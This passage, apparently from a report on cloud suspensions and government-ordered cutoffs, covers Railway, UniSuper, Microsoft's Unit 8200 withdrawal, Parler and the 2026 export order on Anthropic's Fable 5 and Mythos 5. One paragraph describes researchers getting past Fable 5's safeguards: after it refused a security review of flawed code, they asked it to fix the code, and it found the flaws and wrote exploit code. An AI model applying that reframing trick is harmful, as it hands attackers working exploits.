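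Saraceno theorized that Railway had triggered an enforcement rule. This is plausible for a company that runs code for three million users, since a few of them may well have been mining cryptocurrency, but there is no public evidence that it happened. Google has not publicly confirmed that the suspension was a mistake. Railway used the word "incorrectly" while Google's internal review was still pending, though Google's quick reversal supports that description.

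Google did admit to a similar mistake in November 2026, after it disabled a software developer's personal account. It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts and said they produce false positives in rare cases (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Google restored the account within a day, but by then millions of people had seen the developer's complaint.

Google also suspends a Google Cloud project (a group of resources that a customer manages together) and shuts down its workloads if the personal account of the project's only owner is disabled, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Google therefore recommends that every project have more than one owner.

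### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

Railway's data survived, although Saraceno said the company's resources seemed at first to have been deleted. Two years earlier, Google had mistakenly deleted the systems of another customer, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 620,000 members. UniSuper rented a private cloud (a set of virtual machines and storage reserved for it) from Google.

Google's staff had left one parameter blank when they set up UniSuper's private cloud in 2023. The software defaulted to a one-year term and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sent notifications only for deletions that customers had requested, according to CyberInsider's *Google Cloud shares details on incident impacting 620000 people*.

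Members couldn't use their accounts for over a week. UniSuper planned to start restoring services on 9 May 2024, at first with balances from 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024).

Backups made the recovery possible, but accounts differ on whose backups mattered. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) argued that UniSuper would have lost everything it kept at Google without a third-party backup, and noted that copying data between regions hadn't prevented the deletion. Google said extra backups it had made for UniSuper were also accessible, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. If so, the third-party backup may not have been the only surviving copy, but UniSuper couldn't have known that in advance and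 had no control over whether Google's copies survived.

Google said that it had checked its other private clouds of this type and that the same error could no longer happen. That fix doesn't apply to Railway's case, in which an enforcement system acted on the whole account.

### What the standard terms offer a suspended customer

Besides the security, fraud and payment problems described earlier, AWS's standard agreement allows it to suspend a customer for any material breach or for insolvency. The material-breach ground was unchanged in a version dated 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. AWS can also suspend a customer over what the customer's own users do, so a developer that sells access to a model could lose its account because of what one user does with the model.

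The suspension clause in the AWS agreement contains no appeal procedure and no right to retrieve data while the account is suspended. If the problem remains after 30 days, AWS may end the agreement immediately, and the customer then loses the usual 30 days for retrieving content. This could be especially hard on a customer suspended by mistake, who may have nothing to fix.

Compensation is unlikely to cover the damage. AWS gives no service credits for any period of suspension, and the customer still owes the fees it incurs during that time. A customer could argue that AWS broke the agreement because it had not "reasonably" determined that it had grounds to suspend. But the agreement excludes liability for unavailability, lost profits, lost customers and the value of the customer's content. It also caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous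 12 months. For a customer spending $2 million a month on those services, the cap would be $24 million, but the exclusions would prevent it from recovering most of the cost of an outage.

National law may override some of these limits. In September 2025 AWS added references to such law, along with separate wording for customers in the European Union, according to its *What's Changed* (2026).

Google's guidelines describe its procedure in more detail, though they aren't a contract. Google Cloud expects a project's owner to fix a violation immediately, and says it may suspend the project if the owner doesn't. It then emails the owner instructions for appealing. Google can also suspend a billing account over a missed payment or suspected fraud, which stops every project the account pays for. Customers may have to restart some services by hand afterwards.

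Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later. Once the project is marked, Google deletes files in its Cloud Storage service, where a developer might well keep checkpoints, much sooner than that.

Providers also suspend customers deliberately, sometimes because a government orders them to. Microsoft, for example, chose to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit. An appeal against a deliberate suspension is less likely to succeed, because there is no error to correct.

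### An AI developer with everything in one account

Railway hosts applications and doesn't train large models, so the lessons for AI developers are inferences. The training job in the earlier example runs on 10,000 GPUs and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. If its machines, checkpoints and staff logins all depended on one account and the provider suspended that account, the job would lose an average of 2,500 GPU-hours of work, as in any sudden stop.

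Waiting would waste far more GPU time. Railway's machines began to recover three hours and 20 minutes after the first failures. The same delay would waste about 33,000 GPU-hours, and an eight-hour outage would waste 80,000. Railway could bring applications back in batches, but a training job normally needs all its workers at once, so partial recovery would help it less. The provider might also have given some of the developer's GPUs to other customers.

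A checkpoint stored with another provider would preserve the model if the first provider deleted the data or never restored the account, though it wouldn't shorten the outage. The 14 TB checkpoint from the earlier example would take about three hours to copy at 10 gigabits per second, or 19 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. If the developer started a copy every six hours over the faster connection, the latest complete copy would on average be about 3.3 hours old when the suspension began. Restarting from it would mean repeating some 33,000 GPU-hours, a small loss compared with training from scratch.

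The developer would also need to be able to use the copy without the first provider. Railway's applications on AWS were intact but unreachable because one essential table was at Google, and a training job has many such dependencies. The suspended account might hold the copy's encryption key, the training code or the system that staff use to log in. The surest way to find these dependencies is to try restarting the job elsewhere with the main account switched off.

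A developer may be unable to find another 10,000 GPUs at short notice, so for training, a second provider mostly protects against permanent loss. Keeping a finished model available to users is easier. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only 2 TB, so a developer could run a smaller service from the second provider until the first one recovered.

With little effort, a developer can give each project several owners and keep contact addresses outside the provider's email service, so that a suspension notice still arrives. Splitting work into separate projects helps less if they share a billing account, because Google can suspend them all through it. Developers should also guard the keys that give programs access to AI services. In a forum post, *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a customer complained that Google had suspended a business-critical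 project after someone else used the project's account to run Google's Gemini models. Google has not given its side.

Knowing someone at the provider also seems to help. Railway had an account manager and got its account back within minutes. agwa.name's *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again* reports that SSLMate, a much smaller company that deals in website security certificates, waited 12 hours for emails announcing that Google had reinstated its projects, and another seven for full access. Google never explained the suspension. Two cases aren't enough to show that Google treats large customers better, but a developer would be unwise to count on a quick appeal.

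A large AI developer could try to negotiate better terms, such as access to its stored data during a suspension, or a requirement that a person review the account before any automated system can suspend it. Such a review might well have prevented Railway's outage, since even a brief look would have shown that Railway was an established customer paying Google about $2 million a month.

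## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a press investigation into mass surveillance of Palestinians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. People at Microsoft chose which services to stop after a review of about six weeks, and Microsoft says they did so without reading any of the ministry's data. Google's suspension of Railway, by contrast, was automated and stopped everything in the account.

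### The reports of August 2025

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Their reporters had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

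The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between the commander of Unit 8200 and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customised area within Azure. By July 2025 Microsoft held about 11,500 TB of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters couldn't tell how much of this belonged to the unit, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

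Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

### An investigation without opening the files

On 15 August Microsoft announced that it had hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to review the allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the result in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He wrote that the review had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

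Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, gives the same assurance for Covington and its technical advisers. Outsiders cannot verify this, because Microsoft commissioned the investigation and published only a summary. Smith also described the restriction as a matter of principle rather than a technical limit. He wrote that Microsoft does not access customers' content "in this type of investigation", which leaves open whether it might do so in other types.

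A provider has to measure usage to bill its customers, so it can normally see how much storage each customer uses, in which region, and which AI services the customer runs and how heavily, but it can't see from these records what the files contain. The reporters equated 11,500 TB with about 200 million hours of audio, which assumes 128 kilobits per second. The same space would hold about five million hours of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second. Heavy use of transcription or translation would make audio more likely, but the provider still wouldn't know from usage records who was recorded or why.

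Usage records are therefore much better for checking a specific allegation than for discovering misuse. Microsoft's emails and internal documents may have been more revealing, because employees might have written down what the storage was for. Microsoft hasn't said how much its conclusion depended on each kind of record. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

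An AI developer is in a similar position. Its provider could suspend it based on the chip and network measurements described earlier, without reading the weights, so encrypting them would not prevent a suspension.

### Why the first review found no breach

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the ministry once. On 15 May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

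Microsoft warned at the time that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the data in the Netherlands was on Microsoft's own cloud, so neither limit explains the first review's result. A more likely reason is that Microsoft was looking for something else. It was responding to concerns about targeting and harm in Gaza, and when it described its terms that May, it didn't mention mass surveillance. In August, Microsoft said that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations", so the company had a particular unit, place and use to look for in the second review.

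Employees may also have withheld information. Microsoft's head office suspected that managers in Israel had not been fully open about how the ministry used the company's systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that local executives weren't supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but could easily have guessed from hearing that it had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft later decided to re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. This suggests that secrecy rules may have kept some employees from telling head office what they knew, though Microsoft hasn't said so.

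### Stopping some subscriptions and not others

Azure customers divide their resources into subscriptions, each with its own bill and permissions, and Microsoft can disable one while the others keep running. According to the press investigation, as described in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200. Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. It continued to sell software, other cloud services and translation tools to the ministry, and Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would not change.

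Withdrawing particular services is more precise than suspending an account, but how easily a provider can do it depends on how the customer has arranged its work. If a customer runs permitted and forbidden projects in one subscription, the provider has to stop both, find a particular service to withdraw, or look more closely at what each project does. Unit 8200 had a separate area in Azure, which probably made its services easier to single out.

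Microsoft also gave the ministry some chance to respond, which Railway did not get. It told Israeli officials the week before the announcement that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms, according to a Guardian report cited in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. The ministry's representatives could submit information showing that their use was allowed. But Microsoft decided whether that information was sufficient, and it has not described any independent appeal.

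### How far the withdrawal worked

Most of the data had probably been moved before Microsoft disabled the storage. The Guardian reported that the unit had kept up to 8,000 TB in the Netherlands and moved it out within days of the August article. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, but neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered questions about this. Microsoft has since confirmed that the customer ended up storing its data with another provider, which it did not name.

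Moving 8,000 TB takes about seven and a half days at 100 gigabits per second, and longer on a slower connection. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft had raised the quotas limiting how fast the ministry could move data. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that the complaint includes screenshots from whistleblowers and dates the start of the transfer to 7 August, eight days before Microsoft opened its review. The ICCL argued that the ministry couldn't have moved that much data so quickly without the higher quotas, and that Microsoft had in effect hidden evidence from European authorities.

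Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that moving it was this customer's choice, and that the move "in no way impeded" its investigation. The last point is plausible, because Microsoft didn't intend to read the files and still had its own records. But it doesn't address the ICCL's concern about regulators, who might have wanted to seize or audit the files themselves. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

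If the ICCL is right about the quotas, they give providers another way to control customers. A provider can delay a customer's departure by refusing to raise a transfer limit, without suspending any services.

The withdrawal took Microsoft's AI services away from the unit's project, and the unit probably had to spend time and money rebuilding elsewhere. There is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance. It may also have made a future withdrawal less likely. Globes reported in May 2026 that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Those two companies hold Israel's main government cloud contract, called Nimbus. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Guardian, reported that the contract bars them from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of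 use. A large enough customer can apparently negotiate a contract that prevents a provider from withdrawing services as Microsoft did.

### Developments in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026, along with several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. Globes linked the departures to the investigation. Microsoft did not publicly give this reason and declined to comment.

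In June Microsoft closed the investigation with its factual findings unchanged. It promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and further checks when circumstances change. It also described a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that the investigators had not looked at the contents of the military data and that the summary didn't mention the departures in Israel.

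In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026). A new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice group, argued that the checks had failed, since the Guardian had found the misuse and Microsoft hadn't. The June measures address part of this criticism by giving employees more ways to raise concerns, but they don't let Microsoft see more of what its customers do.

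The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted a smaller one. Campaigners turned to the services Microsoft still provided. On 7 December, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the corporate watchdog Eko asked the Dutch data protection regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. They said Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handled security and login functions for the app, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

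### Disagreement over Microsoft's decision

Many human rights groups welcomed the decision but thought it too narrow. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*, 2025). EFF, an American digital rights group, credited Microsoft with responding better than Amazon or Google, but complained in May 2026 that Microsoft still hadn't said exactly which services it had suspended. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the same work could continue under another subscription.

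Others objected to the decision itself, or worried that a company had the power to make it. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that losing the ability to store the calls could harm Israel's security, because the army listens to them to detect planned attacks. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that private companies, like governments, may now use "kill switches", including against a state's surveillance programmes. It said this power brings new responsibilities. A company's managers answer to its shareholders, not to the citizens a state says it is protecting or the people whose calls the state records.

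Smith's explanation was narrower than either position. He wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to sell. He said it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country and had applied that rule to this customer. By presenting the decision as enforcing a contract, Microsoft avoided ruling on the war or on Israel's conduct as a whole. But it still had to judge whether a state's intelligence work counted as mass surveillance, and it did so without examining the recordings.

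### Parler v. Amazon

Four years earlier, an American court had considered AWS's right to cut off Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. AWS said that over several weeks it had alerted Parler to 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material. Because the posts were on a social network, AWS could cite the content itself, while Microsoft had to rely on business records.

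Parler sued on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal district court in Seattle, refused on 21 January. She found that Parler was unlikely to win on any of its three claims.

| Claim | Parler's argument | The judge's reason for doubting it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach | Another clause let AWS end the agreement at once if it had grounds to suspend, and Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules |
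| Antitrust | AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor | Parler had very little evidence of this, and AWS disputed it |
| Interference with business | AWS had wrongly damaged its dealings with users | AWS appeared to have acted because Parler broke the agreement |

Parler also said the shutdown threatened its survival, but it conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. Rothstein added that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent content, particularly so soon after the riot.

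The ruling was preliminary and doesn't mean a provider can suspend any customer it likes. A customer with good evidence that it had followed the rules would have a stronger contract claim than Parler did. But the agreement let AWS suspend Parler as soon as AWS determined there was a breach, so Parler had to litigate while offline. The 2026 version of the agreement still allows immediate suspension.

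AWS said it would preserve Parler's data and help it move. Parler returned with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after going offline. It got its first ruling ten days after it sued, which is quick for a court. The AI developer in the earlier example would lose 2.4 million GPU-hours if it went ten days without its 10,000 GPUs.

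## Government orders carried out through providers in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, and most users regained access after about two and a half weeks. The government sent the order to Anthropic, not to the cloud providers that also sold the models. AWS cut off its customers' access to the models because Anthropic asked it to.

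In the Israeli and Parler cases, the provider decided that a customer had broken its terms, but here a government made the decision and the companies had to work out what it required of them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, such as help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

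Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They gave it code with known and deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review, according to an article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a think tank. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to fix the code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, confirms that the model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

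The government considered the flaw more serious than Anthropic did. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). But the New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to regard the document that had caused the alarm as misleading (Christakis, *The Anthropic episode*). This supports Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, although Anthropic did much of the published testing itself.

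According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the government about the technique. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models through AWS. A cloud provider can evidently do a lot to a customer by what it reports to a government, without using its technical powers.

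Officials spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

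The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

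Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. An account system typically records who pays and how they log in, but not the citizenship of everyone who types a prompt. Checking citizenship is even harder for business customers, since thousands of employees may use a model through one company account. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

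### How AWS, Google and Microsoft removed the models

AWS (2026) explained at the launch that customers could use Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for hosted models, or through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Anthropic could presumably switch off the second by itself, but it needed AWS to act on Bedrock. In its notice to customers, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown, a website that tracks outages, has a copy of the notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and a Reuters brief confirms the wording. IsDown recorded the AWS notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's own notice (IsDown, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

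AWS had advertised Bedrock's ability to keep customers' data in a chosen region. That made no difference here, since AWS withdrew the models everywhere.

Heim and colleagues described the difficulty of cutting off a single model. That difficulty arises when customers run their own models on rented machines. When the provider hosts the models, each request specifies which model to use, so the provider can refuse requests for Fable 5 and keep answering those for Opus 4.8.

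Microsoft's clearest public notice came from its subsidiary GitHub, which suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding tools on 12 June, "following Anthropic's announcement", and kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft Foundry, its Azure service for renting AI models, also continued to sell other Claude models. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft moved Claude in Foundry to general availability on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Foundry runs the models on Azure, but the service-level commitment to customers comes from Anthropic.

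The interruption is least publicly documented on Google Cloud. Its Vertex AI service had by then become part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June, but the entries for the following two and a half weeks don't mention its removal. Access evidently stopped, because Anthropic said on 30 June that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". It isn't clear whether Google and Microsoft's Foundry team disabled the model themselves or Anthropic could do so remotely.

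Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products also had to respond. At GitLab, which hosts software projects, users who selected the model in its chat tool got errors until engineers removed it from the menu, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Users could switch to another model manually. A business that had set up an automatic replacement would barely have noticed the interruption, unless it needed something only Fable 5 could do.

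### Restoring access, first to a list and then to everyone

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Small group of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Restored | Restored |

Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This solved the nationality problem because Anthropic could now check whether an organisation was on the list, which an account system can do far more easily than enforce a rule about each user's passport. If the first letter had used such a list, Anthropic might have been able to keep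 some customers online.

The Commerce Department had assessed the risk that the models would be diverted to others and found the safeguards appropriate for those partners, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter didn't mention Fable 5, which most of the affected customers had been using. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

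By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls that day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised designated government partners early access to some future models for testing before release.

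Classmethod confirmed in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again on 1 July. Customers had no part in the negotiations and could do little except wait or use another model.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

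The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

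Whether these powers cover a hosted model depends partly on what is being exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest fit, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
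- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might qualify. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if the model's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.
- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but it has the weakest support in past practice.

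Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions that the department issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on them for years, and the department still had them on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that the department lacked the power to control remote access.

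The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The department could argue more convincingly that a model capable of writing attack code is unlike the ordinary software in its old opinions. That might support controls on some answers or some users. It's harder to see how a rule about military intelligence in particular countries justifies requiring a licence for every foreigner, and Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented.

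A customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, also questioned this new use of the law. Lifting the controls gave the courts less reason to decide the matter quickly.

Advanced GPUs are already subject to export controls, and a foreign developer that trains its own models on GPUs rented in an American cloud uses them remotely. If remote use counts as an export, the department could send a similar letter to a cloud provider and require a licence for that developer's access.

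### Why the clouds kept selling Claude in March

Three months before the export order, the same cloud providers had also faced government pressure over Anthropic and changed very little. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically used for foreign adversaries. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

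Microsoft's lawyers reviewed the designation and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Department of War. Google and Amazon also continued to offer it outside defence projects, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, which cites CNBC's interviews with company spokespeople. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* quotes a Google vice-president as saying he had "no plans" to change anything in his area. Some defence contractors, however, told their staff to switch to other models.

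The designation concerned the Department of War's own purchasing, which allowed Anthropic to argue that it could apply only to work on the department's contracts. The clouds' other customers had no such contracts. The June letter named the two models and covered every foreign person in the world, with criminal penalties for mistakes. Anthropic had a plausible argument that remote use wasn't an export, but relying on it would have meant continuing to serve foreigners and risking prosecution. The company complied the same evening and objected in public.

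Commercial interests probably influenced the cloud providers too. If they had dropped Claude in March, they would have lost a product their customers wanted, when the order didn't clearly require it. To keep selling Fable 5 in June, they would have had to defy both the government's apparent wishes and a request from the model's developer.

In both months, the cloud providers did what Anthropic wanted, or at least what it asked for. Neither episode shows what a provider would do if a government ordered it to cut off a customer that wanted to stay online. Two cases involving Microsoft in 2025 are closer to that situation, although they concerned email and office software rather than AI.

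### The International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigation of Israel. The sanctions barred American people and companies from providing him services. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

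Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both statements can be true if the court kept its service while one person lost his account. They don't show who disabled the account, since either Microsoft or an organisation's own administrators can usually do this. If the court did it to avoid a wider cut-off, Microsoft's denial would be accurate, but the sanctions would still have taken effect because the court depended on an American supplier.

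The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Because of the sanctions, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services a few days later. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to withdraw them from an Indian one.

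Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, while the case was still pending and the court had not ruled on whether the sanctions applied. The lawsuit may well have prompted the restoration, but the timing doesn't prove it. Microsoft had some reason to be cautious, because its subsidiaries in the European Union must obey EU sanctions.

Microsoft read the Pentagon's designation narrowly but seems at first to have read the European sanctions broadly, even though Nayara was outside the European Union. How a company interprets an order therefore depends on more than its wording. Breaking sanctions can bring heavy penalties, while wrongly cutting off one refinery might have few consequences for a provider unless the refinery sues. Nayara could get a quick hearing in its home country's courts, but Khan had no comparable remedy against sanctions that named him personally.

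### Whether June 2026 was a "kill switch"

European politicians quickly took the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as proof that Washington could switch off their countries' technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". President Macron warned that France wouldn't buy models that someone could turn off this way, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). At CEPA, Rostoum concluded that the United States had shown it could use AI access as a tool of foreign policy on its own, with immediate effect around the world.

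Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed. He argued that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, Americans included, since it had first asked Anthropic to take them down voluntarily. Export controls were simply the fastest legal tool available, and they distinguish between Americans and foreigners. Other laws fitted poorly:

- Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.
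- The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing what companies produce, not for recalling a product.
- No American agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

Christakis also compared the order with the American encryption controls of the 1990s, which restricted exports but not use at home. He still criticised the nationality rule because it shut out a French or British security team protecting a hospital but did not stop an American criminal.

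His account of the government's original aim is persuasive. It would be strange for an order meant to put pressure on Europe to begin by asking Anthropic to withdraw the model from Americans as well. But his account explains the first two weeks better than what followed. The British government asked for an exemption and the United States refused. When the Commerce Department began to make exceptions, it started with more than 100 American institutions, while allied governments and companies waited. This preference lasted only a few days and may have reflected which organisations officials could check most easily. Still, foreign customers had less influence over the outcome than American ones.

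Calling this a "kill switch" also exaggerates what stopped. Users lost two models that had been on the market for three days, and every other Claude model kept working. They kept their rented machines, stored files and accounts, unlike Railway, which lost its own when Google suspended it. A government order to suspend whole accounts would do far more damage.

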